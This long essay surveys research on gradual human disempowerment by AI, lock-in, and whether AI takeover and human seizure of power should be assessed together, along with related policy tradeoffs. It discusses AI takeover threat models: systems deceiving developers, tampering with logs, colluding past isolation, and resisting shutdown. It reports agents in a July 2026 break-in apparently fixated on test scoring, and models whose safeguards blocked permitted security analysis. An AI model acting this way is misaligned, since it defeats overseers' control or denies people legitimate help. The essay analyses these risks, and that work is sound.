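The society in this example may remain rich and orderly throughout, but Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a slow process that ends in collapse. Under her "accumulative" hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She contrasts this with the conventional "decisive" hypothesis, in which an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential.

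The disruptions include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, the spread of false information and job losses. Researchers usually treat these as social problems, separate from existential risk, but Kasirzadeh argues that they can also be the early stages of an existential catastrophe. For example, a payment system failure might cause short-lived disruption in a country whose citizens trust their government and banks. It could set off further failures in a country where people had lost that trust and hospitals were already short of money.

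Kasirzadeh does not say where the critical thresholds lie. This makes the hypothesis hard to test, because a society close to a threshold may look much like one going through temporary difficulties.

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales gives a similar account with more varied outcomes. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), he claims that AI will cause several distinct harms, that these will do much more damage together than separately, and that the combined damage will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

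The harms are worse together because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest. Unemployment and inequality can cause unrest. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as when Covid left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks. Rich people have the most power to act but may have less reason to than others, because they can protect themselves with private hospitals and gated communities. If disinformation also keeps people from agreeing on what is wrong, they may fail to contain a cyberattack or an epidemic that they could otherwise have handled.

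Bales sees three ways this could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries might end up with power and keep it. People might hand most decisions to AI systems that compete on behalf of narrow interests or pursue poor measures of success, such as economic output instead of well-being. Or a misaligned AI might more easily take over a society that had already given it a lot of power and was too disorganized to resist.

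He argues that these claims are plausible, not that they are probable. He assumes without argument that no single actor will dominate the world in the coming decades, that change will be slow enough for people to follow, and that AI agents won't have insatiable aims. These assumptions apply only to the starting point, since one of his scenarios ends in extreme concentration of power. He also deliberately focuses on harms, whereas a forecast would have to include benefits too. For instance, AI might strengthen defences against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers.

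### Evidence from conversations with AI

Nobody can yet observe a whole society losing control in this way, but researchers have studied some of the smaller steps. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) examines how language models and their users influence each other's beliefs. A model learns opinions from people and repeats them to other people, whose opinions then go into the training of the next model. Users may take a model's answer as independent evidence when it partly repeats what they and others said earlier, so everyone can become more confident without learning anything new.

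Qiu and colleagues first built a mathematical model in which one AI and a group of users try to estimate some unknown quantity. With N participants in total, including the AI, the group fails to settle on the true value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's. With 100 users and weights of 0.1 and 0.05, the left side is 0.5, and the group eventually finds the truth. If both weights rise to 0.2, the left side is 4, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. A billion users would not automatically make the problem worse, because people tend to trust each source less as groups grow.

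They then simulated 100 people with a small language model. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from an online debating forum and repeatedly consulted an "authority", another copy of the model that had read everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the opinions ended up close together near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated people were told how much to trust the authority and had no new facts from outside to correct them.

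Finally, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts in the users' own messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. If the feedback loop exists, this variety should shrink over time, and start shrinking faster when a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

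On the main measure, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data, although one of these results depended on the measure of variety used. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred. People may have started using the new versions for different tasks. A narrower range of concepts also doesn't show that people hold false beliefs, let alone permanent ones. A better test would randomly assign people to different chatbots and follow their beliefs over time.

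In a larger study, *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked at whether AI users give up their own judgement. They used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements or lead the user to act against their own values. In some, people asked dozens of times for the exact wording of romantic messages and apparently sent what Claude wrote. A few later regretted it, one saying "it wasn't me".

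Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, which could still mean up to 1,500 in the sample. In separate data from users who had rated their conversations, moderate or severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed. The study mostly measures the potential for harm, since the researchers usually couldn't see what people did afterwards.

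Users were also more likely than average to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Consumer choice is supposed to be one of the ways people keep the economy serving their interests, but if people like products that weaken their judgement, competition between companies may make the problem worse. However, these findings are about individuals, who can still vote and own property even if they let Claude write their romantic messages.

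### Whether people could use AI to defend themselves

If AI systems reliably do what their owners ask, owners could tell them to protect their investments and to warn them of any loss of influence. Voters could ask AI for the same warnings and elect politicians who promised to share the wealth. The blog post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments may stop caring about citizens whose work they no longer need, and that power may pass to a few capital owners, executives and officials. But it objects that Kulveit and colleagues give little reason to expect these few to lose power too, unless their AI is misaligned.

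Owners depend on a state that enforces their property rights. Today someone who loses his savings can go back to work, but he couldn't if nobody wanted to hire people. Even the most powerful people might not be free to act on a warning. A president who was told that military AI was making his generals irrelevant might keep using it because a rival country would use it too. An executive might accept a gradual loss of control in return for several decades of wealth.

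David Duvenaud, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, draws two historical comparisons in an interview with Rob Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings once held absolute power and became figureheads. The comparison with kings is weaker than it looks, because Charles I was executed and James II was deposed in open conflicts with Parliament. The aristocrats are a closer fit, though many of them stayed rich, and other people took their place. Neither case shows how everyone could gradually lose power at the same time.

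The objection therefore defeats the strongest version of the claim. If AI stays obedient, the more likely result is that most people lose their influence and a few keep theirs. That would still be bad for the majority, because their AI advisers could tell them exactly what was wrong but that would not give them any means of changing it.

People might also resist long before they reached that point. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes Kulveit and Kasirzadeh for describing feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. In his view, they imagine a society that moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although new technologies have usually provoked political movements and conflict. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, so fear of losing their jobs could cause an upheaval before AI could take those jobs.

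This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and other attempts to push back but argue that these may fail because pressure to automate comes from the economy, the state and culture at the same time. The disagreement is mostly about timing. Strikes work while employers still need workers, and protests work while the police might refuse to break them up. Jedlička is probably right that the outcome is open if opposition comes early, but people who wait until AI has replaced the workers and police will have much less to bargain with.

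### A catastrophe without a date

Ord, as Kasirzadeh quotes him, thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, the moment at which humanity failed. Gradual disempowerment might have no such moment. If people handed over more decisions every year, and each year lost 5% of the remaining expected value of the future, no single year would come close to the 50% or 90% loss that Greaves suggests as a threshold. But over 50 years the losses would compound to about 92% of the original value, since 0.95⁵⁰ is about 0.08.

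The simplest reply is to count all 50 years as one event, since Greaves's test doesn't require an event to be quick. Sienicki and Sienicki offer another criterion, under which disempowerment becomes permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. Losing a job to AI doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a government's reliance on AI for advice, as long as people can still overrule the AI or remove the government.

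This gives the catastrophe a boundary, but one that would be hard to recognize at the time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking labour's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions made by AI and the complexity of new laws. These measures could show that human influence was declining, but not the last year in which people might have recovered it.

### Misalignment, lock-in or something else

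Gradual disempowerment could end in several ways, and they don't all belong in the same class:

| Who can still change the direction of society? | What the AI systems are doing | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| A few owners or officials | Obeying them | Entrenched power |
| No human | Pursuing aims that nobody intended | Misaligned AI in control |
| No human | Carrying out the separate tasks that companies and ministries gave them | Lock-in without a ruler |
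| Most people, if they make a great effort | Any of these | A risk factor, not yet a lock-in |

Gradual loss of influence is separate from misaligned AI and entrenched power only if each system does its assigned task and nobody can change the result. Kulveit and colleagues would call such a society misaligned because it no longer gives people what they want, but that is a broader use of the word than usual. A trading system that makes money for its company is doing what its developers and users intended, even if a million such systems together leave people with no say. Nor is this entrenched power, since no person or group holds the power that people have lost.

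Gradual disempowerment counts as lock-in if the loss of human influence is permanent, because institutions can be locked in without anyone in charge of them. It is therefore best treated as a third route to lock-in, alongside a human seizure of power and an AI takeover. Its origins are more like those of climate change than those of a coup, because the harm comes from the choices of many people, few of whom want the result.

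It may also be the least stable of the three, because a society in which nobody holds power has nobody to defend it against a person or an AI that wants to take over. Bales argues that an AI would need less ability and ambition to seize control of a world that already relied on AI for most decisions. A person trying to seize control would have a similar advantage.

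## Whether misaligned AI and entrenched power belong in one group

A society that people no longer steer could fall to a dictator or to an AI, and either might then keep control for good. This is why some writers put entrenched power and misaligned AI in the same category, although one begins with ambition and the other with an engineering failure. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. What makes a catastrophe existential is the permanent loss of most of the future's value, not the number of deaths.
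2. An AI takeover and a permanent human regime would each hand the future to agents whose aims may miss most of that value.
3. Advanced AI removes the limits that made past domination temporary.
4. People should assess risks together if those risks threaten the same kind of loss and depend on the same technology.

Anyone who accepts all four should assess the two risks together, by comparing them on one scale and checking how any action affects both. This doesn't mean that one agency must handle both, or that one remedy will work for both.

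### Deaths and permanence

The first premise follows from Bostrom's, Ord's and Greaves's definitions of existential catastrophe. It is false under the 2022 US Act, which reserves "existential" for extinction, so someone who uses the Act's definition has no reason to group a tyranny with an AI that kills everyone.

Deaths still matter if we accept the premise. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* explains that an AI might kill large numbers of people because this made its takeover more likely to succeed, or because it actively wanted them dead. Neither has to be true of every takeover. Suppose one takeover kills four billion people and another kills nobody, and both reduce the value of the long-run future from 100 to 2. Both are existential catastrophes, but almost everyone would care which one happened.

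The premise also excludes most cases of concentrated power. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that concentration alone doesn't establish a catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts one of these outcomes has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. A company that supplied 90% of the world's AI would be very powerful, but governments could still break it up. The same standard excludes most misaligned AI, so only the permanent cases of each belong in the group. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were misaligned, but OpenAI contained them.

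### Whether a human ruler would do better than an AI

The second premise seems easier to defend for AI than for people, since a human ruler would at least enjoy friendship, music and food. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* presents, and then criticizes, the usual argument that developers have no good way to point a system at human goals and that goals different from ours tend to conflict with them intensely. By this argument, the outcome a superhuman AI wanted would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.

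Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, doubts that this makes the human safer, though his essay is a rough research note and he has limited confidence in its conclusions. He observes that current AI models are more patient, honest and unselfish than most people, and he thinks training explains the difference. Evolution favored selfishness in our ancestors whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers try to reward only good behavior. Developers can also monitor a model far more closely than a society monitors its members.

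Davidson compares only the people and AI systems that would seize the world, because most people never would and perhaps most AI systems wouldn't either. This gives a different result from comparing averages because nobody knows how widely the values of future AI systems will vary. Suppose an observer scores everyone's values out of 100. People average 50, and nearly all of them score between 30 and 70. AI systems average 60, but any one of them could score anywhere from 0 to 100. If only agents that score below 35 would seize power, a human usurper would almost certainly score between 30 and 35, while an AI usurper could score as low as 0, even though AI systems score higher on average.

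Davidson thinks this example exaggerates the danger from AI. Whether an agent seizes power depends less on how good its ultimate aims are than on whether it respects the law and accepts correction. Developers might fail to make an AI accept correction but still succeed in giving it kind aims. A human who takes over the world is more likely than most people to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous, and might be sadistic or vengeful. Davidson also expects an AI to avoid enormous blunders, though a human ruler who followed AI advice could avoid them too. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

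He himself gives an important reason for doubt. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward success, with much less training in being helpful, harmless and honest. They might then care about finishing projects efficiently and waste most of the future from a human point of view. The July 2026 break-in has given this worry more weight since he wrote, because the agents' apparent interest in how their test was scored is easier to explain as an obsession with results than as kindness.

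A commenter on the LessWrong page for *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to cause extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead, but an AI with unintended aims might kill everyone while pursuing something else. As long as people survive, even a terrible regime might one day give way to a better one.

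Another commenter replied that nobody has ever had enough power to show what a person would do with it. Hitler needed other people's cooperation, and the commenter argued that he might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone he chose with a machine. The first commenter answered that once people have food and safety, most of what they want involves other people, whether it is to be loved or to make everyone cower, so a ruler would want human company. This is plausible, but a ruler who kept people alive to frighten them would preserve little of the future's value.

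Several commenters also questioned whether current models are really kind. A model may only be playing a kind character, and a far more capable system might stop playing it once it faced no consequences. Others replied that a model that acts kindly in every situation is simply kind. No test can settle this completely, because developers can't give a model real control of the world to see what it does.

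### The case for a secure ruler

Seth Herd is more optimistic about people. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd (2026) considers a ruler with no rivals and an obedient superintelligent AI. He estimates a 90–99% chance that this would turn out well or very well, and a 1–10% chance of it turning out very badly.

Herd argues that most historical cruelty came from competition, scarcity and ignorance, and that power corrupted past rulers largely because they could lose it. Leopold II of Belgium brutalized the Congo for its rubber. In the Soviet Union, a regional party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, and slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that he crippled production for years. In Herd's view, a ruler with a superintelligence would not need to seize other people's resources and would get honest forecasts. He could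 make all his subjects rich while giving up almost nothing himself. He would also have centuries to reflect, and Herd expects that safety and good advice would gradually make most people better.

The companion debate, *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), drew several objections. One commenter thinks comfort makes people complacent, and that they often make moral progress because something unpleasant forces them to. A three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and never faces a difficulty he hasn't requested might not grow into the best version of himself, and neither might an adult with unlimited power. Another commenter pointed out that many people are physically safe but still worry about what others think of them. A secure ruler might therefore reshape the culture so that everyone admired him.

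Herd replied that the ruler doesn't have to improve, only to feel slightly more goodwill than ill will towards others, because he can then tell his AI to make their lives better. This is a good answer for the ruler's human subjects, but such goodwill may not be enough to preserve most of the future's value. Herd himself lists the danger that a basically good ruler might fail to recognize that some AI systems are sentient. If most future minds are artificial, as MacAskill expects, that mistake could outweigh everything the ruler did for people.

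Carlsmith, by comparison, gives a 95% probability that a permanent AI takeover would be an existential catastrophe. If Carlsmith is right about AI, Herd is right about people, and "very bad" outcomes count as existential, a permanent human takeover would have to be about 10 to 95 times as likely as an AI takeover to contribute as much existential risk. If Davidson is right, it might not have to be any more likely. All three rely on judgment, and the gap between their estimates shows that little is known about either human or AI rulers.

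The second premise still holds because it requires only that the aims of such rulers *may* miss most of the future's value, which even Herd accepts. But that is no reason to assume that the two takeovers are equally bad.

### Whether rivals would remain

The third premise concerns the limits on past rulers, who grew old, depended on helpers and faced rivals. Advanced AI could remove the first two limits by keeping a ruler alive or preserving his wishes after his death, and by doing his helpers' work.

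It is much less clear that AI would remove rivals. Herd's opponent in the debate, cousin_it, argues that the power needed to threaten the whole world keeps rising, because everyone else's technology improves too. A new virus would face faster vaccines, and a new computer worm would face better-protected networks. A commenter objected that this works only if defence wins against every weapon that small groups could ever build, because a single exception could put everyone at the mercy of whoever built it. Cousin_it accepted that there might be exceptions but thought them less certain than the danger from an overlord.

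Rivals would also affect whether an AI tried to take over. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss an objection from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin. Sharadin argues that although some power is useful for most goals, extreme power isn't necessarily more useful than a moderate amount, and trying to disempower humanity would have downsides. They reply that the downsides would be small for an AI sufficiently superior to everyone else, and that the benefits could be large if its goal had no natural limit, as with "maximize pleasure" rather than "have fun tonight".

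This reply depends on the AI being far stronger than its opponents. If several states and many AI systems had comparable power, an AI that attempted a takeover might fail and lose everything, so it might do better by trading and bargaining. Sharadin's objection is therefore strong unless one AI system is far ahead of its rivals.

However, AI systems might not act as rivals. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, a July 2026 essay on the blog Windows on Theory, describes the misalignment of current models as "bounded", meaning that a model may cheat at its task or ignore common-sense limits but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, developers can use one model to monitor another without much fear that the two will conspire. The July break-in only partly fits this description, because the agents' aim was still related to their test but they worked together even though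 OpenAI had tried to isolate them. An AI monitor could conceivably join in as well.

So the third premise is too strong. Advanced AI could free rulers from old age and dependence on helpers, but nobody knows whether it would free them from rivals. Even if rivals remained, each might entrench its own regime at home. A more defensible premise is that advanced AI could make domination permanent, worldwide if one power gets far enough ahead and on a smaller scale if none does.

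### The same loss from opposite failures

A shared outcome is not enough to make it useful to assess two risks together. An asteroid and an engineered virus could each end humanity, but astronomers looking for asteroids will learn nothing about engineered viruses. The fourth premise avoids this objection by also requiring a shared technology.

Reactor accidents and nuclear wars both depend on splitting atoms, but preventing them requires different safeguards, such as safety valves for reactors and arms agreements between countries. Still, the International Atomic Energy Agency both sets safety standards for reactors and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Both tasks require people who understand nuclear materials and know where they are. AI takeover and human takeover might similarly need different safeguards but share experts and information, such as records of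 who has the most capable models.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung identify a deeper difference between the two risks. An AI takeover requires an AGI that doesn't do what its designers or users want, while a human takeover that relies on AGI requires one that does, at least well enough to carry out the usurper's plan.

Evidence that AI systems reliably follow orders lowers the estimated chance of an AI takeover but should make people more worried about whoever gives the orders. Because the same evidence can move concern about the two risks in opposite directions, any inference from one risk to the other is weaker. This is also the best reason to assess them together, since anyone who looked at only one would count such evidence as only good or only bad news.

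The two risks are only partly opposed. An AI might obey a usurper until he had won and then ignore him, or obey its developer on everything except an order to shut down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore call the relation a tradeoff that depends on circumstances, and they think developers can in principle reduce one risk without increasing the other.

### A cause paired with a degree of permanence

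There is also a logical objection to the pair, which is that the two categories overlap. Misalignment is a cause, while lock-in describes how long a situation lasts, so an AI takeover that lasts forever belongs to both. Dividing illnesses into infections and chronic diseases has the same problem, because some infections are chronic.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) avoids part of this problem by sorting risks by cause and severity separately. The causes are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, which emerge as AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems. The severity scale runs from harming particular people to permanently derailing civilization. But the paper places value lock-in under systemic risks, even though misuse or misalignment could also make values permanent.

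The confusion can distort estimates. Suppose there is a 6% chance of a permanent AI takeover and a 4% chance of a permanent human one, and that they can't both happen, so the total risk of a permanent takeover is 10%. An official whose list has one entry for misaligned AI and another for lock-in might write 6% beside the first and 10% beside the second, because both takeovers are lock-ins. The sum, 16%, counts the AI takeover twice.

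Pairing AI takeover with human takeover solves this problem, because both categories are then defined by who gains control. Either kind of takeover can be temporary or permanent, and lock-in makes it a possible existential catastrophe. Misalignment becomes one explanation of how an AI takeover might happen, just as ambition is one explanation of a coup. The second premise already compares the two risks this way.

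Some cases still fall between the two. *All Watched Over* (2026), also on Windows on Theory, discusses the idea of a powerful AI that loves humanity and governs as a benevolent dictator. It notes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems aligned to human values might one day decide how to distribute resources. People would be in control only as long as they could overrule such a system. Otherwise the AI would be in control, even though its aims were exactly what its developers intended. The label "misaligned AI" therefore doesn't cover everything that might count as rule by AI.

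A commenter on Davidson's essay made the more general point that the two forms of takeover "are not absolutely distinct". Any person who took over the world would rely on AI to observe, decide and act, and any AI that did so would start out inside a human organization. A practical way to tell them apart is to ask who would win a disagreement. If the ruler orders his AI to stop and it stops, he is in control. That could change over time, and the ruler might not find out until the AI refused an order.

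Grouping AI takeover with human takeover still leaves out some kinds of lock-in. The gradual disempowerment described by Kulveit and colleagues can leave people permanently powerless without either kind of takeover, and a treaty or constitution could become permanent with everyone's consent.

### How the two takeovers differ

The table compares typical cases. Individual takeovers could differ, for example if someone deliberately released an AI in the hope that it would take over.

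| | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Who gains control? | One AI system, or many acting together | A ruler, the leaders of a company or another small group |
| Does anyone intend it? | Usually no person does, though the AI may | Yes, the usurpers do |
| Early signs | AI systems deceive their developers, tamper with logs or coordinate in secret | Leaders evade courts and elections, keep the best AI for themselves or make military AI answer to one person |
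| Who can resist? | Developers who can still shut the systems down, governments, and other AI systems if they remain loyal | Soldiers, officials, judges, voters, other countries, and AI systems that refuse illegal orders |
| Which institutions are responsible? | AI companies, outside evaluators and safety regulators | Legislatures, courts, election authorities, military commanders and the press |
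| Chance of recovery | None if humanity dies out, otherwise very low if the AI resists correction | Better while the ruler needs people or has rivals, but very low once AI has replaced both |

Signs of a human takeover may appear well outside politics. *Extreme power concentration* (2026) argues that economic, military and ideological power all tend to turn into political power. A company's growing share of the economy or its influence over what people believe could therefore matter. The article cites a UK government study in which AI models were more persuasive in conversation than expert canvassers. Such advantages are ambiguous warnings, because they can accumulate without a coup under way and most large companies and persuasive speakers never attempt a takeover.

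An AI's refusal to follow its developer's order may be an early sign that the developer is losing control, but if the order was to help with a coup, the refusal protects everyone else. Anthropic, in the document that describes how it wants Claude to behave, asks the model to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that anyone seizing power illegitimately would need, and to refuse to help even if the request comes from Anthropic. An observer can't tell the two kinds of refusal apart without knowing whether the order was legitimate.

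The July essay on Windows on Theory doubts that the AI could know this either. A soldier can go home, read the news and talk to the neighbours, but a model in a classified facility sees only what its operators show it. The essay also argues that it is undemocratic for a company to build models that decide for themselves when to leak a government's secrets. It favours giving legislatures, courts and journalists powerful AI of their own to supervise a government that uses AI. Nobody can hide wrongdoing from such an AI by burying it in paperwork, and its operators can erase its memory after it has examined secret files.

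It is also unclear who can hold AI companies to their promises. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, says that Anthropic's published document doesn't govern the version of Claude supplied to the US Department of Defense. In February 2026 the department demanded access to Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic's managers, rather than the model, refused, because the company would not allow fully autonomous weapons, among other things. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026), in *The Code Is Not the Law*, argue that calling the document a constitution risks obscuring who has power over AI behavior and who is accountable for it. This lack of clarity matters more for a human takeover than for an AI takeover, because an AI company usually has good reason to stop its own systems from rebelling, but its leaders could be the ones seizing power.

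Whether a takeover is existential can depend on the chance of recovery. On the figures used earlier for Greaves's test, a regime does not count as existential under the stricter threshold if people have more than about an 8% chance of eventually overthrowing it. Their chance might well be higher than that under a human ruler who still needed engineers and soldiers, but an AI that killed everyone would leave no chance of recovery.

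### Writers who keep them apart

Anthropic's rules for Claude prohibit helping with either kind of takeover and list the two prohibitions next to each other. Many other writers put the two risks in separate categories, for several reasons.

The Windows on Theory essay considers how AI might have turned out very badly by about 2030. It has separate categories for catastrophic misuse, misalignment, the concentration of power among a few people, and a shift in world power towards authoritarian countries, partly because a measure that prevents one may encourage another. To the author, a scheming AI now seems less likely than it did a few years ago, and would probably give some warning. The author is particularly worried about concentrated power, and gives the example of a government that orders its tax authority to go after political opponents. Human officials might resign or talk to a journalist,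 but AI systems that had replaced them would not.

Yet the same author says that a future controlled by AI or by a few unelected people would not be good, even if everyone were well off. This is close to the second premise, with self-government as the value at stake. The author thus separates the risks for prevention but judges their outcomes by the same standard, which is compatible with assessing them together.

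Its last category, the "hot mess", is a more serious challenge to the pair. Many smaller failures combine until the world is in a very bad state. For example, job losses turn the public against AI, and a terrorist attack then leads the US government to restrict the best models to secret work. China starts its own secret programme, each side fears the other, and one strikes first. The author guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will happen in some way like this. A government that watched only for takeovers might miss a war that began this way.

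Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* also ranks war above takeover by a dictator. Martin separates "misuse", in which human decisions are the main cause of the catastrophe, from "accidents" such as an AI takeover, and then sorts the misuse cases by outcome. He rates a stable, expanding totalitarian regime as low in plausibility and moderate to high in severity, and war as moderate in plausibility and high in severity. He describes these scores as initial intuitions. He worked partly from a 2019 survey in which researchers divided the risk among several AI scenarios. By their median estimates, war, misuse and "other" scenarios made up about 40% of the total, but the researchers' median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7.

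*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats AI takeover as one of several "grand challenges", a category broader than existential risk. It discusses takeover only briefly because others have covered it well. The brief treatment is a sensible division of labour and doesn't imply that the risks are unrelated.

Some people separate the two because they think only one of them is a real risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of public arguments about AI risk, found eight speakers who held that AI is a tool with no will of its own, so any danger to civilization must come from human misuse. Seven warned that concentrated AI power could let a few organizations or states control whole populations. Someone who accepts the first argument would reject the possibility of a takeover by AI but could still fear one by humans. If a government published only a combined estimate, such a person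 might dismiss the whole figure, including the part they would have taken seriously.

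## Measures that lower one risk and raise the other

A government that worries competing AI companies will neglect safety could merge them into a single national project. This would stop the companies from racing each other, but it would give whoever runs the project sole control of the country's most powerful technology. Several other precautions against misaligned AI would also help a would-be dictator, and some protections against dictators would make dangerous AI harder to contain.

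### One AGI project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers merging the AI projects of the United States and its allies into one. The main argument in favour is that a company that stops to test a model may lose its lead to a competitor, and a single project would have no Western competitor. It would also pool the companies' computers, which could extend the American lead over China and give the project time to pause before it built AI far more capable than people. A single project might be easier to protect from spies because it would have fewer security systems that could fail.

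Forethought, a research organization, doubts that these benefits would be large. China might respond by merging its own projects or by trying harder to steal American models. Bureaucracy could slow the work. If the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, its leaders would find it politically hard to pause. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look more responsible.

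A merger's effect on power is easier to predict. It would remove the rivals best able to expose wrongdoing, such as hidden loyalties planted in a model. It would also end the commercial pressure to sell the best models, so people outside the project might only get weaker AI. The government could try to offset this by letting private companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by barring the project from political lobbying. But officials could later withdraw such rules, whereas competing companies have to sell their products to survive.

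Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though the organization considers the question very uncertain. The guess partly reflects its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is under 10%. Someone who put that chance at 50% could accept much of the analysis and still favour a merger if they thought it would substantially reduce the danger.

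The number of projects also affects the balance of power between countries. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) describes eight scenarios, including "The New '90s", in which centralized development strengthens the United States while others trail behind, and "Cold War 2", in which decentralized development strengthens its rivals, especially China. These illustrations can't show which arrangement is safer, but they do show that power can be spread out within a country and concentrated internationally, or the reverse. Several American companies could compete at home while the United States dominates abroad. Even if a single American project faced a strong Chinese rival, Americans could still have no protection against whoever ran the project.

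Forethought thinks the design of AI projects matters more than their number. A single project could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with private companies. Alternatively, several companies could keep competing but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model.

### Obedience and refusal

An AI that always obeys its owner won't resist correction or shutdown, so it is much less likely to take over. But it will also carry out orders that soldiers and officials might refuse. *Liberty by Design* points out that a fully automated institution would have no human whistleblowers either.

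The case for making AI obedient is that nobody can yet be sure it has good judgement. A system free to refuse orders it considers wrong might refuse to shut down, and a deceptive one could use ethics as an excuse to disobey.

Developers can try to build an AI that refuses harmful orders without resisting human control. For example, it might decline to draw up a list of political opponents to arrest, but still let its developers switch it off or retrain it. However, a developer who wanted the list could retrain the AI until it complied, so the protection depends on who can change the model and whether anyone else would notice.

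### Secrecy and openness

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who steals them can run a copy and try to remove its safeguards. Strict secrecy makes theft harder, but it also makes it easier for insiders to plant a hidden loyalty in a model or keep the best model for themselves.

People disagree about whether to publish research ideas as well as weights. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The plan would make research ideas completely public. In the online discussion of the scenario, one commenter argued for almost the opposite, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. The commenter feared that someone would publish an algorithm efficient enough to make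 AI superhuman on modest hardware, after which controlling large data centres would no longer help.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant warned that if only the American and Chinese governments knew the algorithm, each could run many superhuman systems without the other finding out. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* also favours openness, on the grounds that people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them.

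For model weights, a compromise between security and outside oversight is fairly easy to imagine. A company could keep the weights secure but let outside inspectors examine them, and publish its safety tests and a record of who can use its most capable models. Ideas are harder to protect this way, because inspectors who have understood an algorithm will still know it after they return the hard drive.

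### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

In 2019 Bostrom proposed the "vulnerable world hypothesis", that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilization gets much better at preventing crime and at acting together globally. He compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

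Ordinary policing would not be enough against a black ball of this kind. Suppose a new weapon lets one person kill a million others, and one person in ten million wants to use it. Among 8.3 billion people, that makes 830 attackers. Police who stopped 99% of them would still miss about eight, who could kill eight million people.

Bostrom therefore considered near-total surveillance, in which everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true, and he acknowledged that such powers could help a despotic regime. A government able to stop every secret bomb-maker could also prevent the opposition from meeting in secret, and that power would last long after the original danger had passed.

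More limited surveillance can work if a dangerous technology needs something rare. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes limits on the computation used to train an AI, which governments would verify by tracking specialized chips. Inspectors could then watch data centres instead of people. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that restrictions under Plan A might prevent her husband from ever buying a useful home computer. Another reader answered that such restrictions might be necessary only if consumer demand for computing power grew rapidly. The objection would become much stronger if someone discovered an algorithm that made ordinary computers dangerous, because inspectors might then have to monitor homes too.

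### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, no company or government can cut off the model's users. Independent researchers can study the model, and small companies can build on it. But anyone can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it after discovering a dangerous flaw.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* reports that Hugging Face used GLM, an open model, to analyse the July break-in. According to the article, it could not use Anthropic's models because their safeguards prevented them from helping with this kind of security work. This is good evidence that open models can help defenders, but an attacker could use the same model. Forethought notes that restricting the spread of AI becomes more important the more the technology favours attack over defence.

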